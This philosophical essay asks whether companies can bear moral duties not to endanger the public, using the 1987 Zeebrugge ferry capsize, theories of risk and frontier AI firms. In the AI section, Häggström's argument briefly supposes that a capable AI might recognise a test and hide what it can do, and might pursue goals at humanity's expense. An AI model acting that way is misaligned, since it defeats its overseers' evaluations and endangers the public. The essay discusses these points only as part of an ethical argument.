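# Whether corporations can bear moral duties not to endanger the public

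## What it means to say a company has a duty

Corporate moral responsibility is a topic in moral philosophy and the philosophy of law. It concerns whether a company can itself have moral duties, break them and deserve blame, or whether only the people who own, run and work for it can. In everyday speech, people often talk as if the company can. *Business Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples "Costco treats its employees well" and "BP harmed the environment in the Gulf of Mexico", which name a company where a person's name would usually go. Such sentences may be literally true, or they may be shorthand for talking about many people at once. The loss of a British car ferry in 1987 is a standard case for examining this question.

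### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the night of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, Belgium, for Dover with its bow doors open. The sea flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) gives the death toll as 193. The formal investigation, which reported in September 1987, could confirm 188 deaths.

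Mr Justice Sheen, the judge who led that investigation, looked beyond the obvious culprit, an assistant boatswain who was asleep when the doors should have been shut. According to *When Tragedy Strikes, Who Is to Blame?* in The Independent, the inquiry criticised a lack of delegation by management and an overall "malaise", and described the company, P&O European Ferries, as "infected with the disease of sloppiness". It also found that no single individual had responsibility for safety. This fault is odd because nobody had neglected the job of overseeing safety, since the company had not given anyone that job.

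The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, describes the criminal case that followed in *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996). The inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 the Director of Public Prosecutions began manslaughter proceedings against the company and seven individuals. The trial opened at the Old Bailey in 1990 and collapsed after 27 days, when the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, including the captain. Prosecutors then dropped the case against the other two, the chief officer and an assistant bosun, and the jury acquitted them on the judge's instruction, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

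P&O was acquitted because the jury could convict it only if someone senior enough to be "identified" with the company was guilty of manslaughter, and the evidence against every such person fell short. The court never held that the company had run its ships properly. The legal scholar Eric Colvin, whom the Law Commission quotes, saw "a yawning chasm" between the inquiry's moral condemnation of the company and the company's legal position. Parliament later created a new offence in a 2007 Act. In *Corporate Responsibility*, the campaign group Disaster Action traces that Act back to the Herald.

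The Law Commission lists similar disasters from those years: the King's Cross underground fire of 1987, which killed 31 people; the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, which killed 167; and the Clapham rail crash later that year, which killed 35. In each case an inquiry severely criticised an organisation, but no manslaughter conviction followed. The King's Cross inquiry faulted London Underground partly because no one person had overall responsibility. The Clapham inquiry found that the errors went "much wider and higher in the organisation" than the staff at work that day. The Commission reported a widespread public feeling that the law should not put all the blame on junior employees when their employers run the service, profit from it and may be at least as culpable.

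That feeling is good evidence of what people believe, but it is ambiguous. Someone who wants the blame to go higher may want it to reach the directors as individuals, and have no view about whether the company itself is also to blame.

### Four claims about one company

A person who says that P&O was responsible for the deaths could mean any of the following:

- The company caused the deaths.
- The company must pay for them.
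- The company had a duty not to put its passengers in that danger.
- The company deserves blame.

It is possible to accept some of these and reject others, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The claim that the company caused the deaths assumes the least about the company. The open doors and the sea also caused the deaths, and neither did anything wrong. The claim means roughly that the passengers would have lived if the company had organised its work differently. That can be true of an organisation whether or not it has anything like a mind.

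Paying compensation also doesn't show that a company did wrong. Most of the compensation claims over the Herald ended in settlements, according to The Independent, but people often have to pay, or suffer a penalty, for things that were not their fault. The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed such arrangements as vicarious liability. *Collective Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives some examples. The law sometimes makes parents liable for what their young children do, and the US Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for a whole crew, including those who did nothing wrong, because several sailors misbehaved. There may be excellent reasons to make companies pay, since they have money and insurance and victims need compensation, but those reasons would apply even if companies were incapable of doing wrong.

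To say that a company had a duty is to say what it ought to have done, whatever actually happened. In the Zeebrugge case, the claim is that the company ought to have had a reliable way of making sure that the bow doors were shut before the ferry left, in addition to any duties of the crew and managers. If the company had this duty, it also had it on earlier crossings that ended safely. A company imposes a risk on people when it raises the chance that they come to harm, even if no one is harmed.

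Blame looks back again. To be blameworthy is to have breached a duty without a good excuse, so that blame is deserved.

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that corporations are fit to bear responsibility for their actions, which is a stronger claim than that they cause harm or must pay for it. He similarly distinguishes causing an outcome, being accountable for it and being responsible for it. A dog that has chewed a shoe is responsible for the damage only in the causal sense. The dog's owner is accountable because she has to answer for the shoe and replace it, even if she took every reasonable precaution. An agent is responsible in the full sense if it is a fit target of blame when the outcome is bad and of credit when it is good. Pettit's conditions for this are, in brief, that the agent faced a choice that mattered morally, could judge the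 options on their merits and could act on that judgment.

Pettit does not list duty separately among his three conditions because his notion of responsibility presupposes it. An agent can be to blame for an outcome only if it was required to do better. For companies, it helps to state that requirement explicitly, since some people will want to say that companies have duties without saying that they deserve blame.

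### Why duty and blame have different conditions

Suppose a crewman assures a ferry officer that the bow doors are shut when they are open, and the officer gives the order to sail. The officer had a duty not to take the ship out with its doors open, and he breached it. But if he had good reason to trust the crewman and no practical way to check, he has a good excuse and is not blameworthy.

The conditions for having the duty are fairly light. The officer has to be the kind of thing that can grasp a requirement and act on it, and he has to be in a position where the requirement applies. Nothing about how the voyage turns out comes into it. For the officer to be blameworthy, two further things must hold: he broke the requirement, and he had no good excuse. (Some philosophers and lawyers would say that an officer with a good enough excuse never breached his duty in the first place. The present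 usage keeps breach and excuse apart, because in the case of companies different arguments bear on each.)

Excuses come in degrees. An officer who was exhausted, or under heavy pressure to keep to the timetable, may deserve less blame than one who was rested and careless. A small child who wanders onto the bridge and pulls a lever has an exemption rather than an excuse, because the child lacks the abilities that blame presupposes and so cannot be blamed at all. Those who doubt that companies can be blameworthy usually think companies are exempt in this way.

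Ignorance is the most important excuse for endangering people, since those who do so often say they did not see the risk. Under the two-part test the Law Commission settled on, a person who failed to notice a risk of death or serious injury deserves blame only if the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable person in the same position, and only if they were capable of seeing it at the time. The test is at least clear for the sleeping boatswain, but both parts are hard to apply to P&O. It is hard to say who the reasonable person in a company's position would be, or whether the company was capable of seeing whatever its best-informed sailor could see or only what reached the board.

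Anything blameworthy must have had a duty, so a successful argument that companies can be blameworthy also shows that they can have duties. But even if only creatures with feelings can deserve blame, and companies have no feelings, it would not follow that companies have no duties. That would follow only if having a duty also requires feelings, which needs a separate argument.

### Moral agents, legal persons and group agents

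A moral agent is something, such as a normal adult, that can have moral duties and act rightly or wrongly. A legal person is something the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. P&O European Ferries was a legal person, so prosecutors could charge it with manslaughter. A group agent is an organised group that forms its own judgments and aims and acts on them.

Being a legal person, being an organised group and being a moral agent are different things, so the law did not settle the moral issue when it made companies into persons. A newborn baby is a legal person, since it can own a house, but it has no duties. A shell company with one bank account and no staff is a legal person but hardly a group. A smuggling ring may be well organised, with aims and a division of labour, and have no legal existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the philosophical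 issue as whether firms are moral agents *as firms*. This question concerns the firm itself, rather than the legal entity or the sum of the firm's members.

The last part of that depends on a contrast between an organised group and a mere collection of people. Peter French, one of the first philosophers to defend corporate moral agency at length, called these "conglomerates" and "aggregates". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the crowd around a car accident as an example of an aggregate. People drift in and out, and they share only a location. The veterans of a particular war are also an aggregate, though they share a past. Saying that the crowd behaved badly can only mean that various people in it did, and each of them bears a share of the blame.

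A conglomerate, such as a company or a university, has procedures for making decisions and taking on new members, and it stays the same organisation while the people in it change. David Cooper, an early defender of collective responsibility, argued that because a club or a nation can exist without any particular set of individuals, statements about the club do not translate into statements about particular people. Sports teams and local charities are borderline cases between a crowd and a large company. Where they fall depends on their size, how elaborate their organisation is and how committed their members are to shared goals.

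Virginia Held used an example to test whether an unorganised group can be morally responsible. Three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building, bleeding from the leg and in need of a tourniquet. They can't agree on what to do first or how to organise themselves, so they do nothing. Held concluded that this "random collective" is morally responsible for failing to turn itself into a group that could decide. The encyclopedia's entry describes this conclusion as puzzling, with some reason. Each pedestrian could have stepped forward, and once each is blamed for not doing so, there seems to be no blame left for the group.

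An organised group might bear fault beyond the faults of its individual members. Feinberg called such a fault "collective but nondistributive", meaning that it belongs to the group and does not divide up among its members. The missing safety job at P&O may be an example, because the fault lay in how the company arranged its work and not in a lapse by whoever held the post. But someone had the power to create the post, so a critic could still try to trace the fault to that person.

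Organisation alone does not make a group a moral agent. An ant colony divides its labour and outlives its individual workers, but no one thinks it has duties. A defender of corporate duties has to explain what a company has that a colony lacks.

### The AI firms and the three main answers

The same difficulty arises with frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In May 2023 the heads of three of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. These firms therefore cannot easily claim that they never considered the possibility of grave danger, although experts disagree widely about how large the danger is. It is harder to say who is endangering the public. One team gathers the data for a new system, others train and test it, and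 executives decide when to release it, with the backing of a board and investors. Each may take reasonable care, yet together they may create a risk that none of them would have chosen. If only individuals can have duties, perhaps nobody has breached one.

Philosophers have given three main answers to whether a company can be a moral agent.

One answer is that companies are full moral agents, subject to the same standards of duty and blame as a competent adult. Pettit argues that any conversable agent (roughly, one that others can reason with and hold to its word) is fit to bear responsibility for what it does, and that corporations are conversable agents. French also takes this view. On this answer, "P&O was wrong to endanger its passengers" can be true of the company itself, whatever is also true of the captain and the directors.

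On a middle answer, companies are agents of a limited kind. They act and perhaps have duties, but they lack something that human agents have, and philosophers differ over what that is. *Collective Responsibility* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites David Sosa, who holds that a group has a mind only in a derivative sense, as a construction out of its members' minds. It also cites Larry May, who defends group intentions but locates them in the relations between members and says only that they can be treated "as if they are collective". Someone who thinks companies have duties but exempts them from blame would also hold a version of the middle answer.

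The remaining answer is that companies are not moral agents at all. On this view, called individualism about responsibility, only human beings are ever morally responsible. In 1948 H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" because he took it to mean blaming people for what others had done. R. S. Downie gave another reason: "Collectives do not have moral faults, since they don't make moral choices". Jan Narveson allows that calling a company guilty may make sense as metaphor but denies that it is ever literally true. An individualist can still think P&O's managers behaved badly and agree with every criticism Sheen made, but will want to know which people each criticism was about.

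## What a duty not to endanger the public requires

If P&O had a duty to make sure its bow doors were shut, it also breached that duty on any voyage that began without a reliable check but ended safely. It is not obvious who could complain about those voyages. The passengers walked off at Dover unhurt, and most never learned of any danger. A duty not to endanger is a duty not to impose unjustified risks of serious harm on others. Anyone who believes in such a duty has to explain what is wrong with a risk that never turns into harm, and what makes a risk unjustified.

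### What is wrong with a risk that comes to nothing

Philosophers often use Russian roulette as an example of imposing a risk that causes no harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, imagines someone playing it on a man called Smith. The chamber is empty, and Smith never finds out. Playing was clearly wrong, yet Smith has no injury, fear or bad memory.

One answer is that the risk itself harmed him. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein defends this view in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). People want not to be at risk, and on some theories of well-being, frustrating such a desire makes a person's life worse even if they don't notice. If she is right, the duty not to endanger is part of the duty not to harm.

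Thomson is not persuaded that risks are harms. She points out that people may well prefer a certain bruise to a small chance of death, but that this does not make the small chance of death a harm. A further difficulty arises when the risk materialises. Suppose two passengers each break a leg, and one had faced a 50% chance of this and the other a 25% chance. If risk is a harm, the passenger who faced the higher chance has suffered more harm overall, which is hard to believe when their injuries are the same. Finkelstein replies that the injury, once it happens, absorbs the harm of being at risk. This correctly gives both passengers the same total harm, but it is unclear why a harm someone has already suffered should disappear because something worse followed.

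John Oberdiek, in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), argues that imposing a risk can diminish a person's autonomy, their ability to plan and lead their own life. He compares it to laying a trap, which takes away the option of stepping safely on that piece of ground even if nobody ever goes there. Enough traps would leave a person with nowhere safe to go. This account seems right about many risks, such as pollution that makes a river unsafe to swim in. It works less well for Smith if he was asleep, since he was not about to use any option that the game removed. It also does not easily explain why it is plainly wrong to endanger babies, who have no plans to restrict.

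Other philosophers hold that people have a right against others imposing risks of harm on them. Thomson calls this the Risk Thesis, and David McCarthy defends it in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997). An advantage of the thesis is that it explains both why Smith could have made the game permissible by agreeing to it and why a bystander could have used some force to stop it, since both are typical of cases where a right is at stake.

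Thomson herself does not rely on such a right. She thinks it was wrong to play roulette on Smith because it imposed a high risk of harm on him and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. This account is enough for asking whether a company can have a duty not to endanger the public. The disagreement about harm, autonomy and rights matters more for deciding who may complain and what the company owes them.

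### Why the duty does not forbid driving

A right against risk is problematic because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. Thomson describes a landowner who carelessly throws a log into the highway. A man who walks to work that way sees it in time. Another man is in Hong Kong that day, but he might have changed his plans, flown home and tripped over it. If people have a right against risk, as the Risk Thesis holds, the landowner seems to have infringed the rights of both men and of everyone else who could have got there. Driving to the shops likewise puts every pedestrian on the route at risk, and if each of them has a right against this, it seems nobody may drive.

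A threshold would avoid this result. Thomson considers one, the High-Risk Thesis, on which people have a right only against high risks, but does not adopt it. She doubts that the risk from the log has a single size, since a man who trips over it may bruise himself, break an arm or die.

McCarthy has a different objection to thresholds, which is more important for large companies. A man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will bear a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each bear a one-in-a-million risk. If the threshold lies between those two risks, only using the pond infringes anyone's right. Yet using the river would cause one death on average, 100,000 times as many as using the pond. A firm with many millions of users is in much the same position as the man if he uses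 the river.

McCarthy therefore keeps the right against all risks but denies that rights are absolute. A person who suddenly needs some of an absent neighbour's medicine to save her life may take it, but she owes him compensation. In general, he thinks, a right may be infringed if doing so brings enough good, and more good is needed when the burden on the right's holder is greater. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10-unit harm with a probability of 0.1 counts the same as a 100-unit harm with a probability of 0.01. Very little good is needed to justify the risk from an ordinary drive, while speeding needs a much better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital.

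The size of a risk and the good it brings cannot be quite all that matters. McCarthy compares a Sunday driver, who for pleasure imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on a man living by the road, with someone who gets the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on that man with a million-chamber gun. The risks and benefits match, but many people would find only the drive acceptable. He suggests that the agent's intentions matter as well. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* distinguishes risk as a matter of probability from risk as a matter of what is normal. That might separate the two cases, because something has to go wrong for a quiet drive to kill a bystander, while nothing has to go wrong for the loaded chamber to come up. Companies seldom intend to hurt anyone, so for them the size of the risk and the good it brings will usually matter most.

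Consent can make a risk permissible even when the benefits alone would not justify it. McCarthy adds that people ought to seek consent before imposing many other risks, unless asking would be too burdensome, as it often is when a tiny risk falls on many strangers. A company can ask its customers to accept a risk when they sign up, but it has no similarly easy way to ask bystanders.

If people have a right not to be put at risk, every driver might seem to owe every pedestrian a small payment. McCarthy answers that a guarantee to pay in full if the harm happens, and nothing otherwise, compensates for the risk just as well and is far easier to administer. This would fit a basic rule of negligence law, that people who were merely exposed to a risk get no redress. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2022) challenges this rule. But such a guarantee is worth something only if the company could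 pay and the victim could benefit, so it would be worth nothing against a disaster that killed everyone.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson held that it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if and only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving fits this test well, because most people who face danger from other people's cars also travel by car or depend on goods that come by road, and the same traffic rules bind everyone. Risk is usually less reciprocal between a company and the public, since the public cannot impose comparable risks on the company. The company would have to show that the people it puts at risk share fairly in the benefits.

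### Small risks, many people and many decisions

Two examples with invented numbers illustrate why large organisations need to take small risks seriously.

Suppose a company's activities add one in a million to everyone's yearly risk of death. No single person has much reason to worry about this, but with about 8 billion people in the world, the company should expect to cause about 8,000 deaths a year. If the deaths are independent, the toll will be between about 7,700 and 8,300 in nearly every year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a single event that killed everybody would also give an expected toll of about 8,000, but almost every year would pass without any deaths, and the company would appear to have a perfect safety record.

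Suppose a company makes twenty releases of a product, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰). A committee that approves any release with a risk below 0.5% would approve all twenty. If a 2% chance of that disaster is unacceptable, the company's conduct as a whole is wrong, even though each decision looked fine to the people who made it.

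The 2% figure depends on the releases being independent. If they all shared one hidden flaw, so that either every release led to disaster or none did, the overall chance of disaster would still be only 0.1%. A more serious objection is that benefits add up too. If one release does enough good to justify a 0.1% risk, perhaps twenty such releases do enough good to justify 2%. This objection is fair, so adding up the risks does not by itself show that anyone acted wrongly. The committee is still at fault if it checks only that each risk is below its limit and never asks what good the release will do. Some total risks may also be too high for any benefit to justify, and McCarthy leaves room for burdens of that kind.

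### The argument that AI companies may not gamble with everyone's lives

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies this kind of reasoning to the frontier AI firms. He begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's close relatives. Any sensible passenger says no. Häggström then turns to the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release a model called GPT-5, and argues roughly as follows:

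1. AI developers may before long build systems that far surpass humans in the abilities needed to take over the world. Unless the developers succeed in giving these systems suitable goals, the systems may pursue other goals at humanity's expense, possibly to the point of extinction.
2. It is wrong to impose a risk of this kind on everyone unless its probability is below some limit.
3. The developers have to show, before release, that the probability is low enough.
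4. They have not shown this, and their present methods of testing cannot show it.
5. The people at risk have not consented.
6. So it is wrong for the leading companies to go on building ever more powerful systems as they now do.

Much of the dispute about AI risk concerns the first premise. Häggström himself says the timing is open to reasonable debate. However, the argument requires only that the probability of a catastrophe exceed the limit in the second premise, even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

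He does not say exactly where that limit lies. A probability of 10⁻³⁰ would not bother him, since crossing a street may carry a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would concern him, because it again amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But he does not rest his case on this calculation, because decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also leaves out future generations, whose lives would make the expected loss far larger, because he thinks his argument does not need them.

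Häggström puts the risk well into double-digit percentages, so for him the exact limit hardly matters. Many people would dispute that estimate, which is why the third and fourth premises are so important. He gives several reasons why testing cannot establish safety. No finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet. A capable system might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers also have to use the system before they know whether using it is safe.

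These are good reasons to doubt that the tests prove the risk is small, but they do not show that it is large. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that the developers bear the burden of proof. That seems reasonable when a company creates the danger, profits from it and holds much of the evidence. It is less clear how strong the proof must be, since hardly any new technology is guaranteed to be safe.

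Häggström concedes that companies cannot ask each person for consent, because if everyone had a veto, one objector could stop any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, and no such catastrophe followed. The lack of a catastrophe does not refute him, just as an empty chamber does not excuse someone who plays Russian roulette on Smith.

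A stronger reply is that not building advanced AI is dangerous too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, says he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because so many other things threaten humanity and AI might help save it from them. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 4% chance of dying out from other causes without AI, and that AI would halve that chance. AI could then add about a 2% risk of its own without making extinction more likely overall. Anyone who also counts the ordinary benefits of AI might accept somewhat more risk.

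If the numbers are right, this is a reason for humanity to take the gamble, but a weaker reason for a company to take it on everyone's behalf. Other people may put the acceptable risk far lower than 2%, and they would die in the same disaster. The company would also have to compare building AI now with both never building it and building it later, after better safety research. And the 2% limit would have to apply to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns that if every new model from every company could carry a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (35, if the risks are independent). He thinks pressure from rivals explains what the companies do but does not automatically excuse it.

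### What the bearer of the duty must be able to do

To have a duty not to endanger others, something must be able to foresee risks, weigh them and refrain from imposing them. A loose boulder above a village endangers people, but it has no such duty because it can do none of these things.

Foreseeing a risk means forming a view, from the evidence one has or could get, of what one's conduct might do to other people. It does not require knowing what will happen. Thomson describes a man who comes home and flips his light switch, which through a series of freak coincidences sends a flash of electricity into the house next door but misses his neighbour. He could not have known this would happen and is not at fault, but in Thomson's sense of "ought" he ought not to have flipped the switch. McCarthy would instead judge the act by its expected consequences. Even if Thomson is right that someone can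 do wrong by creating a danger nobody could foresee, a thing that could never foresee any danger could not use the duty to guide its actions.

To weigh other people's safety, an agent must treat it as a reason in its own right. A firm that counted deaths only as future legal bills would just be comparing its own costs. The example of the twenty releases shows that the agent must also keep track of the total risk across decisions that different people may make years apart.

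Finally, the agent must be able to hold back because of what it has concluded, even when going ahead would be profitable or convenient.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows roughly what this looks like in an organisation. As Häggström recounts, some people worried before the first test in 1945 that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of the physicists thought this would probably not happen, three of them studied the problem more closely, and the test went ahead without complete certainty. The three physicists' report, dated 1946, still called further work highly desirable. People in the project clearly foresaw the risk and weighed it, and someone could have called off the test. It is harder to say whether the project itself did any of this, or only the physicists and their superiors. French looks for these abilities in a company's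 decision structure (its chart of roles and its rules for what counts as a company decision), while Christian List and Pettit look for them in the way a group forms its judgments.

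## French's argument from the company's decision structure

Peter French thinks that facts about who reports to whom and who may approve what can make it literally true that an organisation acted, as well as the people in it. He argued this for companies in his 1979 article *The Corporation as a Moral Person*. According to *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of lecture notes on the article, he concluded that companies are "full-fledged moral persons", with whatever privileges, rights and duties moral persons normally have. A defender of corporate duties doesn't need such a strong conclusion, since a moral agent could have duties without having all of a person's rights.

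### From intentional acts to moral persons

French begins with what people mean when they hold someone responsible for something. Sometimes they only want to know who did it. In the cases that interest French, they also think that person has to answer for it. He calls this accountability. Unlike Pettit, he thinks someone is accountable for an event only if it resulted from their own intentional act.

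Goto (後藤), in *会社道徳主体性（corporate moral agency）をめぐる論争*, a Japanese study of the debate, reconstructs the article in detail. In outline, the argument is:

1. To be morally responsible for an event is to have brought it about by acting intentionally.
2. An event is someone's intentional act if they did it intentionally under some true description of it.
3. When employees decide something through their company's decision structure, there is a true description of the event on which the company acts for reasons of its own.
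4. The company's reasons can differ from those of every employee involved, so talk about its act is not shorthand for talk about theirs.
5. So companies act intentionally.
6. Anything that acts intentionally is a moral person.
7. So companies are moral persons and can be responsible for what they do.

The second premise, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, is that an event is a person's act if the person meant to do it under at least one description. The ferry officer in the earlier example does not know that his bow doors are open. Giving the order, beginning the crossing and taking the ship to sea with its doors open are three descriptions of one event. He does not mean to take the ship to sea with its doors open, but he does mean to begin the crossing, so on Davidson's test the event is his act. It would not be his act if a wave had thrown him against the controls. The test determines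 only whose act it was, and the officer may still have a good excuse.

Axeman (1990), in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*, objects that French cannot borrow Davidson's notion of agency, because Davidson never suggests that an agent could be anything other than a human being. This is a fair point about Davidson, but French needs only the test, which does not mention bodies or brains. A company passes it if there is a true description on which the company does something intentionally. Axeman also objects, more seriously, that any such description is a metaphor, and French needs his third and fourth premises to show that it is not.

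### The chart and the recognition rules

French finds the description he needs in the decision structure, which has two parts. The first is a chart of the positions in the company, showing who ranks above whom and who is responsible for what. French compares the chart to a grammar. The lecture notes illustrate this with chess, where a player has to know that there are kings, rooks and pawns before learning how they move.

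The other part consists of what French calls recognition rules, which correspond to the moves. They allow people to tell a company's decision from an employee's own. Some of the rules concern procedure. A committee at one level decides, and people at a higher level ratify or reject its decision. Some decisions go through several levels of review this way until they reach the top.

In *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency*, Schäckermann (2006) defends French with an everyday example. Profits fall, and the board asks employees to find out why. They report several options, and the company negotiates with its workers and their union. The board then votes to dismiss some of the workers and buy a new machine. Schäckermann argues that so many people have shaped the result by then that it no longer belongs to any director personally.

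The remaining recognition rules require a decision to fit the company's general policy, which French calls the corporation's "basic belief", a phrase he takes from G. C. Buzby of the Chilton Company. He distinguishes this policy from the company's public image. According to Goto, French looks for the policy in sources such as the company's charter, its mission statement and top management's message in the annual report.

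French argues that following the company's procedure makes a decision the company's own, and that the company's policy provides its reason for the decision. He thinks an act that fits established policy can correctly be described as caused by "a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief".

### How Gulf Oil joins a cartel

French's main example is Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. Suppose the company's procedure is for three executives to decide the matter by vote, and all three vote in favour. One can describe this by saying that each executive voted yes, or that Gulf Oil decided to join.

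French makes three claims about these descriptions. First, if all three executives vote yes under these rules, Gulf must have decided to join. Second, casting the votes is how Gulf decides in this setting, not the cause of a separate event. Third, the executives' reasons may differ from Gulf's. One executive may have voted yes because he took a bribe, and the others may have had motives of their own. Gulf's reason is that joining fits its general policy, such as increasing profits.

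The last claim is the strongest reason to think that "Gulf joined the cartel to raise its profits" is not shorthand for what its executives wanted, because the statement could be true even if none of them cared about Gulf's profits.

But the bribe also creates a difficulty. Davidson held that someone acts for a reason only if that reason helps to cause the act. If all three executives took bribes, the policy of raising profits would still justify joining the cartel, but it is doubtful that the policy caused anything. French could reply that it may have played a part elsewhere, for example by explaining why the proposal came to a vote or why nobody in the company tried to reverse the result. If the policy played no part anywhere, the profit motive was only a cover story, and it is hard to see what the company's own reason was.

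### Two releases of an AI model

Suppose a hypothetical frontier AI firm has a published safety policy. Under the policy, the firm may not release a model until outside testers have found that the help it would give someone making a biological weapon falls below a stated limit. A committee of five votes on each release, and the chief executive has to sign.

In one case, the testers finish their work and the model is under the firm's safety limit. The committee votes four to one for release, and the chief executive signs. One of the four wanted to protect her bonus. On French's rules, this release is plainly the firm's intentional act. The firm's reason is to sell a new product that meets its safety limit, and the bonus is a reason only for that committee member. If the model later helps someone do serious harm because of a weakness the testers missed, the firm is accountable for releasing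 it.

French's rules identify whose act it was to release the model, but a separate argument has to show whether the firm was wrong to take that risk. Perhaps the limit was sensible and nobody could have found the weakness, in which case the firm has a good excuse. Or perhaps the limit was far too generous, and the firm imposed an unjustified risk by following its own policy exactly.

In a second version of the case, a rival is about to release its own model, so the committee votes before the testers have finished. The vote is again four to one, and the chief executive signs. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the release violates the safety policy. French holds that a company recognises a decision as its own "not only by the procedure of its making, but by the policy it instantiates". If the safety policy is the relevant one, the release is the act of the chief executive and the committee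 only, and not an intentional act of the firm.

That is hard to believe, because the firm's engineers put the model on the firm's servers and customers pay the firm to use it. Worse, on this view a company could avoid responsibility for its most dangerous decisions by publishing strict rules and then breaking them.

French could respond with his distinction between policy and public image. If the firm regularly cuts testing short when a rival is about to release something, its real policy may be to keep up with its rivals, and the published policy may be mostly for show. In that case, the release would fit the real policy and so be the firm's own act.

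Davidson's test offers another solution, even if the safety policy is sincere. "Releasing a model before the tests are finished" violates the policy, but the same event is "launching this year's main product", which fits the firm's business plan. The firm would then have released an untested model in much the same sense that the ferry officer took his ship to sea with its doors open, except that the firm's committee knew about the tests.

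This second reply may count too many acts as the company's, since almost anything employees do will fit some company policy under some description. A worker who secretly tips chemicals into a river, for example, is also cutting costs. His act seems not to be the company's because nobody with the authority to approve it did so. French would therefore do better to use procedure to decide whether an act is the company's, and policy mainly to explain why the company did it. This amendment is sensible, but it would require him to give up part of the rule he stated.

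### Whether the chart describes the company

John Danley, an early critic of French, doubts that organisation charts show how companies actually make decisions. For example, a committee may have formal authority over a decision but wait for the founder's opinion before making it.

Lecture notes on Danley's reply to French, also called *Corporate Moral Agency*, set out a dilemma. If the structure is the official one, it misdescribes how people make decisions. If someone redraws it to fit whatever people do, it is no longer a standard for distinguishing the company's acts from other acts. Danley adds that if the structure, including the company's charter, defined which acts are corporate, a company could never act illegally, because charters normally authorise only lawful business. Any crime would fall outside the structure and be somebody else's act. This would be an odd result for French,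 whose own example is a cartel, which competition law often forbids.

French's comparison with grammar suggests a reply that weakens the dilemma. The grammar of a language depends on how its speakers generally talk, yet they can still recognise a mistake. Similarly, a company's real rules are those its people generally accept and enforce, whether or not anyone has written them down. If everyone at the AI firm treats the founder's agreement as necessary, it is necessary, and a manager who releases a model without it has broken a rule. A company can also have an accepted practice of fixing prices, whatever its charter permits. This makes the structure harder to discover, because an outsider has to study how people behave as well as what the documents contain, but the structure can still serve as a standard.

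Many dangerous decisions never go through anything like a board. Schäckermann describes a production manager who, without any meeting or minutes, tells a supervisor to skip a machine's maintenance in order to meet a target. Schäckermann still holds the company responsible, because companies have controls, such as regular reports and whistle-blowing procedures, that exist partly to catch orders like this. But if the controls should have caught the order, that shows only that the company failed to stop it, not that the company gave it.

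French ties responsibility to intentional acts, which suits a cartel better than the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster. Nobody at P&O seems to have decided that no one should be in charge of safety. Davidson's test helps to some extent, because the company intentionally ran a ferry to Dover that night, and "running a ferry with nobody in charge of safety" describes the same act. French's organizational chart also helps, because it has a gap where the safety job should be. But to show that the company was at fault, one would also have to argue that it ought to have noticed the gap.

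In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) raises a different worry about organisation charts. He imagines drawing one up for an organisation that consists of himself, his reader and Boris Johnson, none of whom know each other. Its policies allow him to commit a crime, and he paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. Clearly no group painted it. French can easily answer that he meant a functioning decision structure, and only Strudler follows this one.

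Strudler's underlying complaint is that French never explains what ties employees to the structure and makes them part of a single responsible agent. Being on the payroll seems too arbitrary a tie. If Volkswagen fired the arborist who trims its trees and then hired his new firm to do the same work, it would be strange for the trimming to stop being Volkswagen's act.

But French need not accept that result. Volkswagen decides to have its trees trimmed in both cases, just as a man decides to have short hair whether he cuts it himself or pays a barber. The company's agency depends on who decides for it and under what rules, and the people who carry out the decision need not be part of the agent. Strudler would probably reply that this leaves only the managers, and that blaming the company adds nothing once we have blamed them.

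### Crowds and companies

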